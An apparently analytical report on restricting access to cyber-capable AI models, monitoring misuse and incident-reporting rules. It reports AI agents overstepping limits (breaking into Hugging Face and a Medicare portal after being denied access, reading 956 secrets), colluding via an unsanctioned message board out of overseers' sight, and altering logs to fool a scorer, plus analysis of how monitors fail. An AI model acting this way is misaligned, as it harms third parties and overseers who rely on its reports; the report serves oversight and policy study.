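- **Manage access.** The developer decides who may use a riskier ability and on what terms.
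- **Deny by default.** Nobody may use the most dangerous abilities without a specific exception.

Defenders have priority even under the strictest approach, because attackers will probably get something similar later. A company can use all three approaches at once, since they apply to abilities rather than whole models. In Anthropic's September models, for example, every Fable 5.1 user can use code search, but only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1 directly.

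A developer that follows *Asymmetry by Design* first assesses how dangerous the model's abilities are, whether technical controls can reduce them, and whether customers could increase them through further development. It then works out which abilities help attack, defence or both, and which defenders could use them. After that, it sets a goal for choosing recipients and assesses the candidates.

The guide describes three types of recipient. Keystone defenders are skilled organizations that many others depend on, such as the maintainers of a widely used operating system. Low-maturity critical actors provide essential services but have little security expertise. Lower-criticality force multipliers do not run essential services, but their work can protect many other people. An independent researcher might be one.

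Which group should get access first depends on the developer's goal. A developer that wants to remove flaws from common software should start with the people who maintain it. One that wants hospitals to survive an attack may need to give them something quite different from a model that writes exploits.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose mostly keystone defenders for Project Glasswing, its program for defenders. The project began in April with about 50 organizations that used Mythos Preview to scan their own code. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including organizations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

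The partners use the model to find flaws, write patches and check software before release. Anthropic also suggests using it to simulate attacks, detect threats and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list those requirements, describe any identity or network checks, or give grounds for removing a partner. A full checklist might help an impostor, which is a reason to keep parts of it private. But publishing a rule that partners lose access for sharing an account would not help attackers, and partners would know what to expect.

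By Anthropic's count, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, or about 200 per partner in under two months. At the same rate, 200 partners would find 40,000 in the next two months. The real number would probably be lower, since the first group included some of the largest software makers, but someone would still have to verify and fix each flaw, which Anthropic considers the bottleneck. It would therefore make sense to base decisions about admitting more partners partly on how quickly maintainers are clearing the reports they already have.

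Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 do, Glasswing's 200 partners would be 0.1% of the total. To reach more, Anthropic planned to expand a separate Cyber Verification Program that would allow Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. Giving more people narrower permission is a reasonable compromise if the safeguards can keep users to the permitted task.

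### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI has published more about the terms of its program, Daybreak, which gives approved defenders models that refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused defenders' requests. In August, OpenAI divided the program into two tiers. The table gives the terms as OpenAI described them in late November.

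| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Ordinary customers, without applying | Organizations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Businesses and other organizations; a few individuals have access as an exception |
| Models | General models with standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some others; standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Fewer refusals on general models, including both Astra models; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
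| Intended work | Code review, threat modelling and patching | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research |
| Identity and network checks | No Daybreak checks | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Stronger verification; for GPT-6 Cyber, requests through the programming interface must come from approved network addresses |

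GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in every run on the UK institute's hardest range, is available outside Daybreak and in Blue with standard safeguards. Only an organization with Red approval can use it with fewer refusals, and only when it switches Daybreak on for the request. An administrator must first enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, so an employee who asks the same model for ordinary programming help can remain subject to the standard safeguards.

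Users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product for customers, and OpenAI stresses that a purchase does not guarantee approval. Its overview gives only one specific ground for losing access, which is an individual's failure to meet the account-security requirements, including the physical key, by 1 October. Users who break the Cyber Abuse Policy presumably lose access too, but the overview describes no procedure for removal or appeal.

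Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red differ greatly in how they handle advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. In a test included in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% in Daybreak Red. Blue removed the outer filters, but the model's own training still made it refuse. Blue can help defenders sort through flaws or study malware, but they generally need Red to produce a working exploit.

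ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a similar gap on a later exploit test, where GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra in Daybreak Blue refused all of them. The test shows what each tier permits but little about Astra's skill, because Astra keeps its standard safeguards in Daybreak Blue.

A model that refuses fewer requests must also stay within the limits its user sets. International Business Times reports that in OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exploited an out-of-scope service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in none of the runs.

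Security keys and network lists protect against a thief who has only a password, but they don't show why an approved person wants the model. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up, joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. The licence shows who he is, but a criminal without a record could have uploaded one too.

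Every new member also adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse. Suppose each member organization independently has a hypothetical 1% chance per year of having an account stolen or misused. With 50 members, the chance of at least one case per year is 39%. With 200 it is 87%, and with thousands it is close to certain. A large program therefore has to monitor what its members do after admitting them.

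### What the restricted models found

OpenAI's largest published result comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most cloud servers and every Android phone. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which OpenAI's cyber model confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The model also drafted a patch for each flaw.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of how agents built the exploits. One group of agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered for security and that ordinary users could reach. A second group searched it and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents tested each bug in a virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 in 30 hours. Agents then wrote exploits for the most promising bugs, and OpenAI traced the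 1,169 that worked to 948 distinct flaws. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw.

International Business Times reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached full control through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. Such an exploit is just as dangerous, but a patch for the assigned flaw would not stop it. OpenAI added an independent check for this, and its researchers review every exploit and patch before sending it to the maintainers.

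Ten days after the run began, Linux developers had put patches for 61 of the 948 flaws (6%) into the main kernel. Another 43 had provisional patches, and 299 more were under public discussion. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a statement that all the flaws OpenAI announced had been patched, but OpenAI's figures contradict this for Linux.

The table compares the main claims with what people outside the two companies have confirmed.

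| Claim | Source of the claim | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 severe flaws found by Glasswing partners | Anthropic | Little for the total; FreeBSD separately confirmed a flaw found with Claude in March |
| 948 exploitable Linux flaws | OpenAI | Linux developers had patched 61 after 10 days |
| 81 severe Firefox flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated them as high severity and released many fixes |
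| A severe flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, found with GPT-5.6 Cyber | OpenAI | Google fixed it |
| Two unknown flaws in software for managing power-plant protection equipment | OpenAI and the industrial security firm Dragos | Dragos ran the test in its own laboratory, but as OpenAI's partner |

The Firefox result has the best support. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, told Help Net Security that the browser had already been checked with several generations of frontier models before GPT-6 Cyber found more severe flaws. The Linux run showed a similar jump. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 flaws with the same set-up. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may therefore still contain hundreds of flaws that the next model can find, so defenders need a new head start with each generation.

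### A rural hospital applies

A rural hospital might have one administrator, who looks after all its computers and has no record of security work. Such a hospital would have little chance of joining Glasswing because it doesn't maintain software for others and an attack on it would affect thousands of people, far fewer than the 100 million Anthropic has in mind for most partners. Daybreak Red is open to organizations, but the administrator has no obvious use for a model that builds exploits.

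Daybreak Blue is a more realistic option for the administrator, who could buy a paid plan and a security key, pass the identity check and apply as an individual. OpenAI also considers how well an applicant could strengthen the wider security community. This counts against someone who protects a single building, but the administrator might well be accepted.

Approval would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the model finds 200 weaknesses in the hospital's systems and the administrator can fix five a week. Fixing them all would take 40 weeks, and an attacker may need only one. The model can help by ranking them by danger. But many of them will be in purchased software that only the vendor can repair, so the hospital may gain more from its vendor's access to a good model than from its own.

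OpenAI is backing a $1 billion program that subsidizes model access for government agencies and essential services with few resources, according to International Business Times. The subsidy will help if cost is the obstacle. Justicz told Fernholz he spent about $5,000 to find several exploits, which is a lot for a small hospital. But a hospital that lacks staff to install patches would benefit more from a second IT administrator than from a cheaper model.

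A skilled outsider could also do the work. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, so an approved security firm could apparently test the hospital's systems at its request. But the firm could not pass its Daybreak access on to the hospital, or build the model into a service for such customers under the ordinary terms. OpenAI directs firms that want to offer such a service to a separate partner program. That program may matter more than either tier for a low-maturity critical actor like the hospital, which needs someone to find the problem and stay until it is fixed.

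### Large firms, small defenders and attackers

Vetting favours large firms. Glasswing selects participants for their reach, and Red excludes nearly all individuals. The early users of GPT-6 Cyber include Mozilla, Cisco and the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August, OpenAI had described both Daybreak tiers as open to approved individuals, so the rules for individuals have become stricter. In June, the US government influenced which customers got GPT-5.6 Sol first.

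This preference makes sense because one repair by a company that makes hospital software can protect every hospital that installs it, whereas giving one hospital access mostly protects that hospital. But the rules also exclude people whose work helps others far beyond their own organization. Fernholz reports that Justicz, who does security work as a hobby, used GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw affecting servers that run Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He pointed the model at code where he had found a bug years earlier, and it found the new flaw in two hours. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, issued a patch.

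Justicz complains that OpenAI has since made Blue less useful for finding vulnerabilities. The published terms partly support him. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol or either Astra model. On those models, Blue members face the same safeguards as the public, although OpenAI says it is working to give them reduced refusals on Astra.

Attackers, meanwhile, can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Some security professionals told Fernholz that this puts them at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on the task. In July, the UK institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If that still held in December, the best open-weight models would match closed ones from roughly May to August, around the time of GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue members have versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer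 GPT-6 Sol that refuse fewer requests, so they should be at least level with such attackers when searching code.

Defenders are worse off when they need an exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol in Blue completed only 2% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, while an attacker's modified model might refuse none. Defenders sometimes need a working exploit because, as with the FreeBSD flaw, it can be the only convincing evidence of how serious a problem is. They can also run open-weight models, as Hugging Face's staff did in July, which limits how far vetting can set them back relative to attackers, but then the restriction no longer gives them an advantage.

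OpenAI could reduce the unfairness without opening Red to everyone. For example, it could admit individuals if software maintainers have confirmed their earlier reports, because such a record is harder to fake than a stated purpose. Justicz would qualify because of the Debian patch. The hospital's administrator would not, but probably doesn't need Red.

### How much time restriction buys

The time that a restriction leaves for installing patches, before attackers have a comparable model, is

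installation time = lead − time to find flaws − time to prepare patches

Suppose defenders get a model 150 days before an open-weight rival catches up. If they need 30 days to find the flaws and 90 to prepare patches, 30 days remain for installing them. Suppose also that every 30 days, half of the machines still unpatched install the update.

| Lead over open-weight models | Days left to install | Machines updated in time | Days left for a group admitted 56 days later |
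|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | 2 | 5% | None; patches arrive 54 days late |
| 150 days | 30 | 50% | None; patches arrive 26 days late |
| 7 months (213 days) | 93 | 88% | 37 |

The UK institute's range of four to seven months therefore includes both nearly useless and very valuable head starts. Slow vetting also shortens the head start it is meant to protect. The last column uses the 56 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Glasswing's June expansion. With a lead of 150 days, organizations that joined in June would not finish patching before the rival appeared, although they would benefit from the first partners' repairs.

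Automation can considerably shorten the first step, finding flaws. OpenAI's agents listed possible Linux bugs in 12 hours, and the full scan and analysis took 10 days. If finding flaws takes 10 days instead of 30, the shortest lead in the table leaves 22 days for installation instead of two. Repairs are harder to speed up because maintainers must check that a patch works and breaks nothing else. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* cites Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled between the start of 2026 and October.

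Repairs show some signs of catching up. The Tom's Hardware article *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes now arrive faster than new bug reports in BPF, one part of the Linux kernel. Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks most other areas have not reached that point. Linux also has more people to sort through reports than most open-source projects.

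The calculation treats finding, patching and installing as separate steps, but they overlap. Early patches can reach users while the search continues, which gives those users more time than the table shows. Once a patch reveals a flaw, attackers may need only a weaker model to exploit it. Restricting the strongest model therefore protects users most against flaws that nobody has published yet. Once the patch for a hospital's software is public, the hospital's safety depends mainly on how soon its administrator installs it.

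## Monitoring and incident reporting

Once a model is in use, its developer needs to know when someone misuses it or when it acts outside its authorized scope. Monitoring means collecting and checking signs of these problems while the system runs. Incident reporting means telling victims, regulators or the public what went wrong. A company can report only what it has noticed, so weak monitoring also delays reports.

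### Requests, actions and consequences

A developer can monitor what users ask, what the model does and what happens in the world afterwards. A criminal who splits an attack into innocent-looking questions may get past a check on requests, but the commands the agent runs may reveal the attack. If an agent attacks a target nobody asked it to attack, the request contains no warning. When someone runs a downloaded open-weight model, outsiders can see only the consequences.

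| What is monitored | Signals | Who sees them | How quickly | Cost to privacy or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | Prompts, uploaded files, patterns across accounts | The developer, and sometimes a reseller | Seconds for a classifier; hours or days for a human reviewer | Exposes users' code, plans and unrepaired flaws |
| The model's actions | Commands, network connections, use of passwords, written reasoning | Whoever runs the agent, which may be a customer | Seconds or minutes, if somebody acts on the alert | Logs may hold passwords and working exploits |
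| Consequences | Break-ins, malware, strange logins, reports of new flaws | Victims, security firms, software maintainers, police | Hours to months | Victims may have to reveal customer data or their own mistakes |

Monitoring is especially intrusive for security work. A hospital's prompts may describe its network, and a researcher's logs may contain an exploit for an unpatched flaw, so anyone who steals the logs also gets the exploit. Eslamimehr recommends keeping routine records to a minimum, encrypting any fuller evidence, deleting it after a set time and dividing access to it among different roles.

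Eslamimehr also distinguishes risky text from a dangerous person. The system may refuse a request on suspicion alone, but acting against the user, such as by reporting them to the police, requires corroboration, a documented purpose and independently authorized human review. Malicious users are rare, which is a good reason for this caution.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its 10,094 alerts are correct. Harmless sessions are so common that even this fairly accurate detector produces far more false alerts than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

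At ten minutes per alert, one reviewer would need about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to check them all. That reviewer would find one malicious session in every 106 alerts and might well start dismissing alerts too quickly. A company can hire more reviewers, rank the alerts so that reviewers see the worst first, or improve the detector. Even if the detector caught every malicious session, only about 1% of alerts would be correct, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to nearly half.

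Automatic blocking avoids the wait for a reviewer, but with this detector it would interrupt about 105 harmless sessions for each malicious one. That may be acceptable if a mistaken block delays the user by a few minutes and a malicious session could cause serious damage. Closing accounts or calling the police on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. A developer can therefore automate mild responses, such as sending a request to a weaker model, and have people decide on severe ones.

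The share of alerts that are correct also depends heavily on which accounts the detector monitors. If 1 in 10 sessions from a group of suspicious accounts is malicious, about 91% of the same detector's alerts will be correct. An alert about an account with earlier violations therefore deserves more attention than an identical alert about a random customer.

### Detectors that fail together

A developer can use several layers of detection so that an attack goes unnoticed only if a request classifier, a monitor on the model's actions and a network alarm all miss it. If each layer misses 5% of attacks and the misses are independent, all three miss one attack in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

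But the layers may share a weakness. They may use the same underlying model or training data, or depend on one server that an attacker can switch off. Eslamimehr allows for this with a common-cause failure, an event that can disable every layer at once. Let γ be an upper limit on the chance of that event, and let ε₁ to ε_n be the miss rates of the *n* layers when it does not happen. Then

Pr(every layer misses) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_n

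The first term covers the worst case, in which every layer misses whenever the shared failure occurs. The second covers the remaining cases, in which the layers miss independently. If three layers each miss 5% and γ is 1%, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%, which is 81 times the figure for independent layers.

A fourth layer with the same miss rate would lower the bound only to 1.0006%, whereas halving the common cause would lower it to about 0.51%. Adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below 0.5% while γ remains at 1%. To guarantee that rate, the developer has to make the layers less alike, for instance by using models from different companies and keeping the network alarm on separate machines.

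Milder dependence between layers also raises the joint miss rate. For two layers with 5% miss rates, Eslamimehr's formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.25% if the misses are uncorrelated and 1.2% if their correlation is 0.2. Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate such correlations, and γ, from adversarial exercises. But rare shared failures may never occur in an exercise, so a low estimate of γ is hard to prove.

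Layering detectors also adds to the base-rate problem. If any one of three independent detectors can raise an alert and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, together they flag almost 3%, or about 29,700 of the million sessions in the earlier example. Requiring two detectors to agree would remove most of these false alerts but miss more attacks. A developer may reasonably let any one detector raise an alert during a hacking test but require two to agree for public traffic.

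### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents ran on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the test. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
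| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software server; OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
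| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses language models to pick out real signs of trouble from its security records, and a combination of these signs revealed the intrusion. Its staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company.

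Hugging Face could see what had happened in the intrusion but not whose model had carried it out. When it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the models as its own five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

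The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. If they had exchanged such details on 17 July, they might have found the link three days earlier. But the OpenAI staff who asked about customer data were probably not the ones who knew about the July outage.

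### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders saw that agents were using the software server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

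Part of the failure was that, when OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that agents in supposedly separate tests were working together. The repair closed the routes responders had found, but within about two days agents had reached the internet by another route, and they soon built a new message board.

OpenAI also had a gap in coverage. It monitored chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, mainly when its own staff used models for coding, and paid less attention to research runs. OpenAI claims its expanded monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what the incident looked like, and did not say how often the monitor would page staff about harmless runs. A page would have helped only if somebody had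 stopped the tests, which nobody did on 27 June.

OpenAI makes a weaker claim about the classifiers it uses for customers, saying they would have flagged the models' answers on ExploitGym as unsafe. ExploitGym asks models to build exploits, so a classifier that flags exploit-building would flag the assigned work as well as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, seems more useful. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI replayed.

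Speed also mattered on 19 July, when responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems. Some belonged to the company's security-monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to catch it, so a common cause could undermine several layers of protection at once.

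OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because nobody thought stopping was required. The pause still depends on a person, although OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test when nobody answers the page. OpenAI set these targets itself, and no outside rule enforces them.

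Frequent false alarms would make this rule harder to maintain, because each would interrupt an experiment. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which can be more precise. For example, a company can plant a fake password that no legitimate program has reason to use, so almost any attempt to use it deserves attention.

### How far investigators can trust the logs

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent over 70,000 messages and files.

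These numbers also show why alerts from the test deserved to be taken seriously. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, 4% of them joined the board, whereas 0.01% of sessions in the earlier example were malicious. A detector with the error rates from that example would have been right in about 80% of its alerts.

Investigators couldn't treat every log as a faithful record, because METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations it found were small tests, apparently meant to help agents fool an automated scorer, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organizations may have examined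 different records, but the discrepancy is a good reason to keep a copy of the logs where the agents cannot reach it.

METR had to rely on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, because there were about 1,300, many millions of tokens long, and it had only six days at OpenAI. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. When the monitor and the monitored agent are the same model, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

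The agents' chain of thought was unusually informative in this incident because they often wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become a less reliable signal.

METR's findings don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, because the agreed scope excluded the safeguards, the company's response and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also says that, apart from the redactions METR marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting choices to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

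The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. These investigations could take weeks or months, but a narrower report could give victims and the public the basic facts in the meantime.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website about three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but Australia learned of it much later. The agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. After the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it access to some information, the agent found a way in and retrieved non-public data.

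The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of documents that the government released in November:

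| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of past agent runs begun after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered billions of runs, so the base-rate problem must have been severe. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 100,000 false alerts for every billion harmless runs. This may explain some of the first delay, but scale did not excuse delay after the company had found the incident and written it up.

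ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Checking was reasonable, because a false accusation against its own agent would have wasted Services Australia's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August, marked as unconfirmed, and followed it with the details. Services Australia could then have searched its logs while they were fresher and closed the security hole a month earlier.

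Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected to how OpenAI gave notice. The company wrote to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tips about security flaws, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The mailbox was a sensible place to report a flaw, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had used the flaw to get in, so it should have phoned someone with authority to respond.

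The government was slow as well. Its cybersecurity staff began validating the report the following Monday, and the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. Requiring companies to report quickly would have removed the longest delays, but Australia also needed a rule for passing urgent reports upwards.

### Reporting deadlines

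The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to an authority. The EU code requires an initial report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

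California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York will require a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

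The table shows when each deadline would have fallen if the incident had counted and the law had been in force. It assumes that OpenAI knew enough about Hugging Face on 20 July and about Medicare on 12 August.

| Rule | Who gets the report | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days | 25 July | 17 August |
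| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State oversight office | 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| What OpenAI did | The affected organization | No deadline under these rules | 20 July | 10 September |

The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, fits the Hugging Face case best, because it expressly includes cyberattacks and the agents had entered another company's production systems. But the research model that carried out most of the attack was not for sale in Europe, so the duty to report would be clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol's part. The EU also could not yet fine anyone in July.

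California's law covers internal models, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, with a catastrophe defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face suffered no such harm. The only other ground is that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The altered transcripts might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer. Outsiders may never learn how OpenAI interpreted the law, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

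New York's final definition largely follows California's, so its shorter, three-day deadline would not resolve this uncertainty. A developer might still conclude that it had nothing to report.

The Medicare intrusion would probably not have required a report under any of the three rules. It caused no injury or large loss, and a break-in to an old statistics portal may not be serious enough for the EU code. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany. None of the three rules requires a developer to notify the organization whose systems its model entered, which is what Australia most needed. Privacy or computer-security laws may require that notice in some cases, and a contract can also require it.

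All three deadlines also start only when the company knows something about the incident. OpenAI did not discover the Medicare intrusion for up to 54 days, so none of the deadlines would have started during that time. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore meet every deadline and still report months late. A better rule would also require companies to monitor their agents, and would start the deadline when an alert gives good reason to suspect an intrusion.

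A five-day reporting deadline could have made a difference for Hugging Face. On 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that agents had seized administrator control of an internal server. If the deadline had started then, a report would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator might not have acted on the report overnight, but having to write it could have brought the message board to the attention of the leaders who didn't know about it.

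### Reporting a capability before it causes harm

Unlike an incident report, which describes something that has already gone wrong, a capability report warns that a model can now do something dangerous, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a system for such warnings, modelled on how researchers privately report software flaws before publishing them.

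A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, would send evidence of a dual-use capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders (the agencies and companies able to respond) to give them as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. In one of the proposal's hypothetical examples, a developer finds a new hacking ability in an unreleased model and works with the government to use it to protect critical infrastructure.

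The July incident shows what a coordinator would add to existing practice. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw OpenAI's agents had used, so that JFrog could work on a repair. But every organization that runs similar tests also had reason to know that agents could find an unknown flaw, exploit it and share the result with other agents. A coordinator could have warned other laboratories about this behaviour without revealing how the exploit worked. AISI, whose own agents acted outside their scope later that month, would have been an obvious recipient.

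O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties, and want agencies to take responsibility for particular risks. Their proposal built on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it would need a new legal basis. The voluntary testing framework of 2026 gives the government some of the same information but does not cover independent researchers.

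The proposal has its own base-rate problem. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed considered existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. Under a vague duty, cautious companies would report every modest improvement to protect themselves, and the coordinator would struggle to find the reports that matter. Others might stay silent for fear that the law would not protect their reports. A common severity scale would help with both problems. For security capabilities, it could start with plain facts, such as whether the model found a previously unknown flaw, whether it built a working exploit without human help, and whether it acted outside its authorized scope.

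## Suspension and retirement

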